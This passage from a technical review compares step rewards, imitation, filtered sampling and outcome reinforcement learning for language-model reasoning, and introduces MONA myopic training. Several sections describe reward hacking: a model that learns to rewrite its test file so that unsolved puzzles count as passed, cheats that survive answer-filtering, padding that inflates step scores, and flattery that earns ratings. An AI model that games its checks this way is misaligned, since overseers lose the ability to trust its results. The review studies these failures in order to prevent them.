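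On the 500 MATH test problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 64.4 percent with this method and 61.2 percent with answer rewards alone. The larger policy scored 72.0 percent with this method and 69.8 percent with answer rewards alone. With 500 problems, the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 3 points if their errors are independent, so either gain could be due to chance. Ding and colleagues also stopped the runs at different points. The small policy trained for two epochs with answer rewards alone and eight with the PRM, while the large one trained for nine epochs with answer rewards alone and four with the PRM. Scoring with the PRM lengthened each training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds.

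The small policy's score depended heavily on where the cuts fell. The method normally cuts at the tokens where the model was least certain what to write next, which often begin a new thought. When the team cut at random points instead, the small policy scored 2.4 percent, and with segments of equal length it scored 29.8 percent. DeepSeek's team had objected that general reasoning has no obvious division into steps, and these scores are direct evidence that a bad division can ruin training.

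The 7-billion-parameter policy also had a run on PRM scores alone. Its answers became shorter and shorter until it produced meaningless strings.

In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) found larger gains with a method called PROGRS. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the hardest MATH problems and compared PROGRS with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that they ran on answer rewards only. Their PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, so much of what it adds is a forecast of the outcome. PROGRS subtracts the average PRM score of the wrong attempts from each wrong attempt's score, which they call *outcome-conditioned centring*. All three versions below used eight attempts per problem, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

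| Test (% right) | Answers only | Answers and PRM | Answers and PRM, no centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.4 | 74.9 | 67.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 31.3 | 35.1 | 30.8 |
| MinervaMath (university-level problems) | 14.6 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| AMC 2023 (40 contest problems) | 48.8 | 59.0 | 54.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 8.3 |

On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, adding the PRM without centring did slightly worse than using no PRM. Four other ways of combining the same PRM with answer rewards, each with four attempts per problem, scored between 60.9 and 65.7 percent on MATH-500, while the full method scored 74.1 percent. Adding a PRM to an answer check evidently doesn't guarantee better results, and how the two are combined can matter more than whether a PRM is used.

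The advantage also narrowed with a larger policy. At 7 billion parameters, the full method scored 81.5 percent on MATH-500, against 77.3 for the better of two answer-only runs. That answer-only run scored higher on AMC 2023, with 66.0 against 57.0, and slightly higher on both AIME tests. In the small-policy experiments, the PRM had more than four times as many parameters as the policy, so part of the gain may have come from the knowledge of a stronger model. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not the total compute, and they say that scoring by the PRM can substantially increase the compute needed for training.

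The three studies together cover the possible combinations very unevenly:

| Study and test | Policy size | Answers only (%) | Answers and steps (%) | Steps only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.5 billion | 53.8 | 49.3 to 61.1 | 63.7 |
| Ding and colleagues, MATH | 1.5 billion | 61.2 | 64.0 to 66.0 | no result |
| Ding and colleagues, MATH | 7 billion | 69.8 | 70.6 to 72.0 | collapsed |
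| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, MATH-500 | 1.5 billion | 68.4 | 74.9 | no result |

The capability cost is the difference between the first and last score columns. The last column has one good result, from a reward built on written solutions, and one failure. The middle column is useful to a developer who wants the strongest model, but a policy in that column is still rewarded for reaching the right answer in any way the answer check allows.

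### Padding, truncation and fluent mistakes

A natural way to use step scores is to add them, but the sum then depends on the number of steps. For example, a model might make four attempts at one problem. The first is a correct solution in four lines, each with a PRM score of 0.90. The second is the same solution with six true but unnecessary lines added, such as restatements of the question, and each of these scores 0.95 because it contains no error. The third is wrong, with nine harmless lines at 0.95 and one false line at 0.25. The fourth is a short wrong solution whose lines score 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.42.

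| Attempt | Sum | Average | Minimum | Answer advantage plus average | Same, with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 3.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Right, padded | 9.30 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Wrong, padded | 8.80 | 0.88 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, short | 2.72 | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.32 | −1.10 |

The four sums average 6.1, so GRPO would discourage the short correct solution and encourage the long wrong one, even though the PRM detected the false line.

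Averaging removes most of the incentive to pad, but not all of it, because lines that add nothing still raise the average if they score highly. It also dilutes mistakes, so the false line lowers the third attempt's score by only 0.07. Palandye and colleagues also averaged their step reward, and their step-only model still wrote the longest solutions, sometimes repeating steps. If the program counts repeats, a model with three matching steps out of four can raise its score from 0.75 to 0.86 by writing those three again.

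Using the minimum step reward removes any gain from padding and puts the whole penalty on the worst step. PURE does this, and in Ding and colleagues' experiments it scored 64.2 percent on MATH with the small policy, practically the same as the 64.4 percent their own method scored. They object that the minimum discards the PRM's scores for all the other steps. Using the minimum also gives no protection against mistakes the PRM misses.

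The last two columns add the averages to an answer advantage of +1 or −1, leaving out PROGRS's further penalty for scores that fluctuate between neighbouring lines. Without centring, the third attempt gets −0.12, so training hardly discourages a fluent wrong answer. Centring subtracts 0.78, the average for the two wrong attempts, which lowers this to −0.90. Centring does nothing about padding in correct solutions, since the padded one still scores slightly higher.

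Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring reduces noise without changing the expected direction of training. Their argument relies on a standard identity, that the average of ∇ log π(o) over everything the policy might write is zero. The identity doesn't hold for wrong attempts alone, where

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}\, \nabla \log \pi(o)\right] = \nabla P(\text{wrong})$$

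A positive average score for wrong attempts pushes the policy towards wrong answers, and centring removes this push by subtracting the average. In their data the average was 0.56 before centring, so centring works roughly like an extra penalty of 0.56 for a wrong answer, multiplied by the weight on the PRM. Some of the benefit may have come from this stronger answer reward, which would not help an answer-only run because GRPO rescales its rewards.

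With centring, when all the attempts at a problem fail, the answer advantage is zero and training encourages whichever wrong attempts the PRM scores highest. This could help a model make progress on problems it can't yet solve, but the PRM's mistakes also have the most influence in this case.

Summing step signals can lengthen or shorten answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, trace both effects to the sign of the signal. If each step scores +0.2 after normalization, ten steps total 2.0 and four total 0.8, so training favors longer answers. If each step scores −0.2, every added step lowers the total, so training favors stopping as early as possible. They correct for this by dividing the total by the length, and they report that their full method improved on GRPO in every setting they tried.

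Ding and colleagues give a related explanation for their collapsed run. If the first 30 tokens of a solution each have an advantage of −0.1 and a good later token has +2, the losses total 3, which outweighs the gain, and the policy becomes less likely to reach the good token. They present this as a hypothesis and call their proof incomplete. Another of their runs is consistent with the hypothesis. When they normalized PRM scores against the current batch instead of fixed constants, accuracy rose to 64.0 percent, then dropped to almost zero from the sixth epoch. As a policy improves, sound steps can fall below the batch average, and training starts to suppress them.

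A different remedy pays for progress. *SHAPE* (2026) builds on potential-based reward shaping, in which the reward for a step is the change in an estimate Φ of how promising the situation is:

$$r = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{after}) - \Phi(\text{before})$$

With γ = 1, a solution whose Φ rises from 0.4 to 1 collects a total of 0.6 whether it takes four lines or forty. With γ slightly below 1, a line that leaves Φ unchanged receives a small negative reward. *SHAPE* makes γ depend on length and reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens. However, its Φ estimates eventual success, so this robust way of rewarding steps again spreads outcome information over them.

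### Rewards for each turn of an agent

The argument for finer credit is stronger for agents. Zhang (2026) surveys how training assigns credit in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and puts typical agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 spoils such an episode, a single final reward penalizes dozens of sensible later turns as heavily as the mistake itself.

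Liu and colleagues tested their probability-ratio rewards on agents with 7 billion parameters. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop for a product that fits an instruction. In VisualSokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid, where a bad push can be impossible to undo. One version learned only from the episode's result, while the other summed an advantage for the episode and an advantage for the turn, weighted equally. Over three training runs, adding the turn-level advantage raised success from 77.4 to 86.5 percent in WebShop and from 86.3 to 91.7 percent in VisualSokoban.

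The gains are larger than the spread between runs, which was at most 2.8 points, but their size is less certain. The WebShop gain was 6.3 points in one single-run comparison in the same paper and 12.5 in another, and the team chose each run's best score on the validation tasks. Rewards for single tokens helped less than rewards for whole turns, scoring 82.0 percent in WebShop compared with 89.1 percent in the same set of single runs. Adding the turn rewards to the final reward before computing advantages gave 81.3 percent.

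The turn-level part of the advantage depends only on that turn's reward. Used alone, it would have an optimization horizon of one turn, as in myopic optimization. But that reward is based on which episodes succeeded, and the episode-level part is still applied to every turn, so combining the two doesn't remove the incentive to set up a later payoff.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, used judgements instead. Their agents analyse data by writing and running code, and their PRM, a 4-billion-parameter model, can run its own code to check a step. It looks for errors that produce no warning, such as an agent reporting a map with a 5.5-kilometre buffer zone that it had never drawn. It gives half marks to mistakes that the agent can correct, such as guessing the wrong column name, because ordinary PRMs tend to treat this necessary exploration as failure. A language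 model labelled the PRM's training data using error categories that human experts had checked, and it agreed with experts on 86 of 100 steps.

For an episode of T turns with step grades g₁ to g_T, the reward is

$$r = 0.5\, r_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

If the last grade disagrees with the true result, the result replaces it. The result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a successful episode of T turns scores at least 0.5 + 0.5/T, and a failed one at most 0.5 − 0.5/T. A failed episode therefore always scores lower than a successful one, however high its other grades, but the minimum margin shrinks as episodes get longer, from 0.2 for five turns to 0.05 for twenty.

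Agents trained on this mixture reached 78.7 percent on DABench and 64.8 percent on TableBench, two sets of data-analysis questions, and did better on both than agents trained on results alone. The results-only agents' choices became less varied early in training. After 200 steps the entropy of those choices had fallen to about 0.12, and the agents' reward stopped rising. With step grades the entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept growing. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign of more thorough exploration. The formula averages the grades for single turns before training uses them, so every token in an episode gets the same advantage. The benefit must therefore come from better distinctions between whole episodes, not from locating the good turns within an episode.

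Both comparisons test a mixture of step and outcome rewards against outcome rewards alone. They show that adding feedback on turns can improve outcome-trained agents. Neither includes agents trained only on step rewards, so the capability lost by training without outcome rewards remains unmeasured in these tasks.

### Whether results are harder to learn from

The usual theoretical argument for step feedback is that a single number for a long episode gives the learner too little information. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines this argument for a learner with a fixed collection of recorded episodes. Step feedback gives a reward for every action in an episode, while outcome feedback gives only the total.

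A learner can evaluate a behaviour from recorded data only as well as the data covers that behaviour. Imagine 20 rooms in a row, each with two doors that both lead to the next room. The recorded agent chose doors at random, and the learner must estimate how good it would be always to go left. An agent that always goes left takes the all-left route with probability 1, but a random agent takes it with probability 1 in 1,048,576, so the record may well not contain it. In any single room, the two agents go left with probabilities 1 and 1/2, a ratio of only 2. Researchers had generally assumed that step feedback needs coverage of single choices and that outcome feedback needs coverage of whole routes, which would make outcomes exponentially harder to learn from.

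Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single choices is enough for both. The learner fits a reward for each action so that the rewards in every recorded episode add up as closely as possible to its total. It can then hand these fitted rewards to any algorithm that expects step feedback. With H steps per episode, n episodes, a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions that contains the true one, and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most a constant times

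$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C_sa is the largest ratio of probabilities for a single choice, 2 in the example. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with H³ × C_sa, which is 16,000 here, where coverage of whole routes would bring in a factor of more than a million. (The bound omits constants, so neither number is an actual sample size.)

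The proof shows that when many different histories pass through the same situation, reward errors before it can't keep cancelling errors after it. Suppose the learner overrates the left door in room 3 and underrates the left door in room 12 by the same amount. Its total for an agent that takes both doors is still correct. But the record also contains agents that went left in room 3 and right in room 12, and the learner's totals for them won't match the recorded totals.

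Ordinary text generation lacks that property because a language model's situation is everything written so far, so each situation has exactly one history. If every room contained a record of the doors taken to reach it, the ratio for the final choice would again be 1,048,576. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for training on single tokens. Their theorem applies more strongly to a robot, which can reach the same position in many ways, than to a long chain of thought.

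It also assumes that the step rewards are parts of the total. This is reasonable when the rewards measure progress towards a right answer, but not when a supervisor rejects a manipulative step that improves the result, because no one could infer that objection from any number of totals.

A second theorem bears on the padding problem. Jia and colleagues show that using a PRM's estimate of the chance of success directly as a reward can make a worse policy look best, but that rewarding each action for the change it makes in expected success avoids this. For any reference policy μ, the expected sum of these changes along the episodes of a policy π equals J(π) − J(μ), where J is the expected final reward. Because J(μ) is fixed, a policy that maximizes the sum also maximizes the expected final reward.

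From these results, Jia and colleagues infer that any gap between step and outcome training in practice is probably due more to weak algorithms than to missing information. That inference applies to learners that start with a good record of past episodes. In reinforcement learning, a language model has to generate its own episodes. For that setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between outcome and step feedback can be exponential. It also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes alone when the environment is easy enough to cover, so the size of the statistical disadvantage depends on the task.

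## Imitation and filtered sampling against outcome training

Most experiments with step rewards keep the answer reward, so they can't show what a model loses without it. Pure imitation doesn't use an answer reward. Several teams have compared models trained by imitation with outcome-trained copies of the same base model. The results range from imitation scoring 26 points higher to imitation scoring about 40 points lower.

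### One base model trained both ways

The best-known comparison is in a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*. The DeepSeek team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by outcome reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. They trained another copy, without reinforcement learning, to imitate about 800,000 samples they had prepared with R1. Training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one is called *distillation*.

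| Test (%) | Outcome training | Imitation of R1's samples | Capability cost of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 | −25.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 60.0 | 83.3 | −23.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | −2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | −7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | −17.0 |

Imitation scored higher than outcome training on every test. The gap on MATH-500 is under two standard errors and could be chance, but the AIME gap equals almost 8 of the 30 problems. The outcome-trained copy performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, the Qwen team's own reasoning model of the same size, so its lower scores weren't the result of a failed training run.

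The outcome-trained copy made over 5 million attempts but still ended up behind the student trained on R1's samples, probably because those samples contained solutions the smaller model would rarely have found itself. Outcome training gets no signal from a problem until an attempt succeeds, but a demonstration shows the whole solution at once. The student also learned from every token of samples that averaged 5,355 tokens, whereas an outcome reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded.

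Imitation still depended on outcome training here, because the ability in the demonstrations came from it. About 600,000 of the samples were solutions to reasoning problems, written by a version of R1 that had already been through reinforcement learning. The team drew several solutions per problem and kept only the correct ones. That version's training had started with cleaned-up outputs of R1-Zero, which learned from final answers. Preparing the samples took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero.

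The two copies therefore had the same base model, but producing them took very different amounts of total compute. The experiment shows that once outcome training has produced an ability in one model, a developer can pass it on to another with little extra compute. It doesn't measure what would happen without any outcome training. The student also scored lower than the version of R1 that wrote its reasoning samples, with 72.6 against 74.0 percent on AIME, 62.1 against 70.7 on GPQA Diamond and 57.2 against 63.5 on LiveCodeBench.

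The safety case for imitation is weaker here too. If outcome training has taught the teacher to exploit a check, the demonstrations can include those exploits, and a filter that relies on the same check will keep them.

### Copying a stronger model with less data

"Imitation" covers training on three sources of text: demonstrations by people, outputs of a stronger model, and a model's own attempts after a filter has removed the bad ones. What the model can learn depends on the source. Human demonstrations contain what people know and write down, and a stronger model's outputs reflect what it learned in its own training. A model trained on its own attempts gets no solutions from outside, only information about which ones the filter accepted as successful.

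Copying a stronger model doesn't always give the best results. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used a number puzzle in which the model combines three or four integers to reach a target. The model returns its solution and a test file, which it is supposed to leave unchanged. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, a tenth of which were cheats that altered the test file. The student model had 3 billion parameters and 15,000 training examples, a small fraction of what DeepSeek used.

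After imitation, the student solved about 20 percent of the puzzles. Outcome training against the original test file, which the student couldn't alter, raised this to a little over 60 percent, a gain of about 40 points over imitation. When the reward instead came from the test file that the student returned, the student learned to rewrite the test. Its rewarded score exceeded its true score by more than 96 points, so it actually solved fewer than 4 percent of the puzzles, at least 16 points below the score after imitation.

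Both outcome-trained models started from the same imitation-trained model, and only the test file used for the reward differed. So whether imitation training produced a more or less capable model than outcome training depended on whether the model could tamper with the check. Damani and colleagues tried two strengths of a penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model, and found almost as much cheating with either as with no penalty.

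### Copying people

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce 22,000 bug fixes that programmers had written for competition programs. They trained another copy of the model on whether its own fixes passed the tests. Imitation hardly improved accuracy from its starting point of about 50 percent, while outcome training raised it to about 65 percent. On 500 test programs, a 15-point gap is roughly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

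However, the demonstrations contained only the corrected program and none of the reasoning that led to it, so the student could learn that programmers change little of the code but not how they find the fault. The capability loss might be smaller if the demonstrations included written-out debugging.

Although the prompt said to correct the program without rewriting everything, the outcome-trained model also learned to rewrite programs from scratch. The imitation-trained model made small changes like a human programmer's, but many of them didn't work. A maintainer who has to review each change may prefer a small correct patch to a correct rewrite, and the tests don't measure that preference.

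The same team compared imitation with outcome training on short stories, using a language model to judge whether each story was better than one written by a person. After imitating 25,000 popular stories, an 8-billion-parameter model won at most about 2 percent of the time. Outcome training on a judge's preferences raised this to somewhat more than 22 percent, a capability gap of at least 20 points by the judge's standard. But more than half of the outcome-trained model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones, and 30 percent were overwritten. The imitation-trained model's stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops. Damani and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of imitation. The model never trains on its own text, so small errors can compound when it writes.

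The paper's own method, VARL, tries to combine the benefits of imitation and outcome training. It multiplies the outcome reward by a second model's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks. On bug fixing, VARL matched the accuracy of outcome training while keeping the changes small, and on stories it won slightly less often than outcome training alone. In these tests, requiring outputs to resemble human work reduced performance very little when the outcome reward stayed in place, and the large losses came from dropping that reward.

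These gaps are larger than the one measured in 2022 on grade-school problems, where the two approaches nearly tied. The human demonstrations in that comparison showed every step, and the outcome-based method used only filtering.

### Copying one's own filtered attempts

Filtered sampling is much closer to outcome training, and researchers have measured the gap several times. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared it with GRPO on about 860,000 mathematics problems. The paper's filtered method, RAFT, draws four fresh attempts per problem from the current model in every round and learns only from the right answers. A variant, RAFT++, also learns only from right answers, but it corrects for changes in the model between drawing an attempt and learning from it, and limits how far one update can move each token's probability.

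Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested a more limited form of filtering on counting puzzles. One such puzzle is to take the integers from 10 to 40, keep the multiples of 7, reverse their digits and add the results. For the filtered model, all attempts were sampled once from the base model before training, and the model then trained on the correct ones over several passes. GRPO sampled new attempts at each of 300 steps. Both methods used at most 100 training problems, and Chaudhry wrote down his main predictions before any training run.

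| Model and method | Filtered sampling (%) | GRPO (%) | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen 7B, RAFT | 52.3 | 56.3 | 4.0 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen 7B, RAFT++ | 56.1 | 56.3 | 0.2 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama 3B, RAFT | 25.9 | 28.4 | 2.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama 3B, RAFT++ | 27.6 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| Chaudhry, Qwen 4B, one draw, easy problems | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
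| Chaudhry, Qwen 4B, one draw, mixed problems | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Chaudhry, Qwen 4B, one draw, selected problems | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |
| Chaudhry, Qwen 4B, three draws, selected problems | 70.1 | 77.8 | 7.7 |

Xiong and colleagues averaged scores over three mathematics tests and tuned each method separately. With RAFT++, the drop in score is under one point on both models, too small to distinguish from zero without repeated runs. Filtered sampling did better than PPO, an older and more complicated form of reinforcement learning, which scored 52.5 on the Qwen model and 26.9 on the Llama model.

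RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed and fell behind. Its answers had become much less varied by then, and Xiong and colleagues think this left it with fewer new solutions to learn from. GRPO also learns from wrong attempts, which seems to preserve variety, but wrong attempts aren't always useful. In plain reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 or −1, a problem where every attempt fails pushes the model away from everything it tried without pushing it towards any particular answer. Removing such problems from training produced most of GRPO's advantage over that plain method.

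Chaudhry found a larger capability gap, and the result holds up reasonably well. Each GRPO and filtered figure is an average of three training runs. He tried nine settings for the filtered method on each set of problems and only one for GRPO, which should have favoured filtering. The GRPO model wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often, but it stayed at least 6 points ahead even when he counted every cut-off answer from the filtered model as correct.

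His filtered model, however, did not convincingly beat the untrained model's 67.3 percent, so it trailed GRPO by about as much as GRPO improved on the untrained model. Because the method kept every correct attempt, easy problems dominated its training data. A third of the problems in the mixed set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 samples. On the 100 hard test problems, the one-draw models scored between 23.3 and 29.7 percent, compared with 29.0 for the untrained model and 40.7 to 58.0 for GRPO. Limiting the number of samples per problem might have narrowed the gap.

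Drawing fresh attempts for three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. That is not much more than the variation between machines, since a score could change by 2.3 points when Chaudhry tested the same model on another one. Xiong and colleagues drew fresh attempts every round from a far larger set of problems, and their results suggest that a better version of filtering would recover most of the remaining 7.7 points.

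### Why the filter counts as outcome training

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that a filter that checks final answers gives a reward of 1 to right attempts and 0 to wrong ones. By the same identity that explained the centring in PROGRS, the average update on a problem follows ∇P(right), the direction in which the model's chance of a right answer rises fastest, as it does in outcome training. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, makes the updates less noisy without changing the direction for that problem. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Compared with filtering, this increases the weight of a problem with a 5 percent success rate about 2.3 times relative to one with a 50 percent success rate. Xiong and colleagues found that this division made little difference in their runs.

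Filtering is milder than outcome training because it makes wrong attempts less likely only indirectly, by making right ones more likely. When all the attempts come from the original model, training also can't reinforce anything new that the improved model produces later.

Filtered sampling can still reinforce cheating. Suppose a coding model honestly solves a task in 18 of 100 attempts and tampers with the tests in 2. The filter passes all 20, so a tenth of the training examples for that task are cheats. On a harder task with 1 honest solution and 2 cheats, two thirds of the examples are cheats. A developer who chooses filtered sampling to avoid the risks of outcome training therefore loses a few points without avoiding all of the risk.

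### New ability or better odds

How much a developer loses without outcome training also depends on what it does to a model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve and adds no new ability. Their evidence is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

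$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared base models with outcome-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On a set of university-level problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, average success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

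A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves one problem in 30 percent of attempts and the other in 2 percent. After training, the rates are 90 and 0.1 percent. Average success on one attempt has risen from 16 to 45 percent, but average success within 256 attempts has fallen from over 99 to 61 percent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the crossover this way, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solved.

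With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. For 24 of 25, the base model had written at least one sound chain of reasoning. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which beat its base model at every number of attempts. Copying a stronger model added something that outcome training of the small model had not, which fits the DeepSeek comparison.

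Evidence is mixed on whether outcome training expands what a model can solve. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on more varied subjects expands it, and Wen and colleagues argue that outcome training improves the validity of the reasoning as well as the answers. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but other problems increasingly stopped being solvable.

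Failing a problem 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve it. A model with a 0.2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time, so a second batch of attempts from the base model would also have solved some of these problems. In stronger evidence from the same paper, a run that trained only on problems in the lowest success group raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

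*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It proves, under its assumptions, that the base model overtakes the trained model if and only if training reduces success on a range of hard problems that the base model can occasionally solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that outcome training mostly sharpens what a model already does well but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

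If outcome training only raises the odds of success on each attempt, a developer who forgoes it can recover much of the lost capability with extra attempts, provided that something can recognise the right one. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time needs six attempts to match one that succeeds 45 percent of the time, which in Leike's terms is a 500 percent tax in computing. Given 256 attempts and a perfect checker, Yue and colleagues' model without outcome training would have beaten a single attempt by any of six outcome-trained versions by more than 42 points. But few real tasks have a perfect checker, and an agent that has deleted the wrong file can't just try again. For those uses, the loss is the full gap on one attempt.

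If outcome training adds ability, extra attempts can't close the gap, and longer training may widen it. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model. In Chaudhry's experiment, at least, the difference was in reliability. The untrained model solved 98 of 100 test problems within 64 attempts, and neither GRPO nor filtered sampling improved on that.

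## Myopic training of language models in two-step tasks

When an agent takes more than one action, outcome training can reward an early action for a later payoff. Farquhar and colleagues tested training that doesn't do this in their paper on MONA, which appeared in January 2025 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Their two language-model experiments keep the grades fixed and change only how many earlier actions each grade is used to train. The line-by-line training on grade-school problems in 2022 had also used a one-step horizon, but it changed the grader too.

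### The MONA objective

In situation s_i, an agent chooses an action a and receives a reward r. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy π that chooses

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big[\,r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where T is the last step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because of the sum, it can pay to accept a low reward now for a higher one later. Myopic optimization drops the sum, which is the same as setting γ to 0.

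With nothing in its place, the agent would have no reason to prepare for anything. MONA therefore puts some foresight back through the reward:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big[\,r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\,\big]$$

The environment gives the *instantaneous reward* r^I for the action itself. The *approval reward* r^A is the overseer's advance estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the episode.

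Suppose a support agent can guess at a customer's problem or read the manual first. Guessing earns an immediate reward of 0.3, but the overseer expects little further benefit from it and gives an approval of 0.1. Reading the manual earns no immediate reward, but the overseer expects it to help later and gives an approval of 0.6. A purely myopic agent learns to guess because it is trained only on the immediate reward. A MONA agent is trained on the sum of reward and approval, so it learns to read the manual (0.6 against 0.4). If the manual turns out to be useless, the MONA agent will keep reading it despite later failures unless the overseer changes the approval.

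The instantaneous reward can still be an observed result. If an agent writes a program and a computer immediately runs it, the test results can be used to reward writing it. MONA only prevents those results from being used to reward the agent's earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each, and then run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on them.

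A model trained this way may still plan. Language models learn to write coherent paragraphs by predicting one token at a time, and a myopically trained agent keeps whatever foresight it had before, but training no longer pushes it to plan for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues formalize this with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each action to the things it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation in the episode, while under MONA they end at the current step. One of the remaining paths leads to the overseer's approval, so an agent can still gain by making an action look better than it is.

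### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action gets a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters its user to get a better rating. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high return. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but not for single-step ones.

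Farquhar and colleagues think this is a good tradeoff because an agent has fewer options in one step and can't use an early action to corrupt the evaluation of a later one. They call this argument pragmatic, and it depends on step size. They advise making each step as large as the overseer can accurately evaluate, but well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model won't carry out a multi-step hack. The first half of a hack might happen to look good to the overseer, and the model could then exploit it with its next action. Or the model might have picked up a tendency to cheat from another part of its training.

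### The same rewards with two horizons

Both language-model tasks have two steps, and every agent is a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. A fixed copy of the same model grades the first action, which produces the reward r₁. A program grades the second, which produces r₂. The two training methods use exactly the same rewards and differ only in one cell of this table, which leaves out discounting:

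| | Credit for the first action | Credit for the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | r₁ + r₂ | r₂ |
| MONA | r₁ | r₂ |

Any difference in the results must therefore come from the horizon, chance, or the training settings, which the team picked so that both methods would work. The ordinary agent also gets the grade for its first step, so the baseline is not pure outcome training. The comparison measures what a developer loses by shortening the horizon, not by adding or removing feedback on steps.

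### Writing tests, then code

In the first task, the agent gets a short programming problem and writes ten tests for it, each with an input and the expected output. It then writes a program and is rewarded based on its own tests. The task models future work in which people rely on an AI system to help define success. The team started from a public set of basic Python problems, rewrote and extended it with a larger Gemini model, and discarded problems where 20 sampled solutions disagreed too much. That left 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with 10 to 20 held-out tests used to compute the true score.

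The grader gives each of the agent's tests 1 point if the input is valid and the expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. Whether the tests cover the problem does not affect these scores. The program's score is the share of the agent's tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character.

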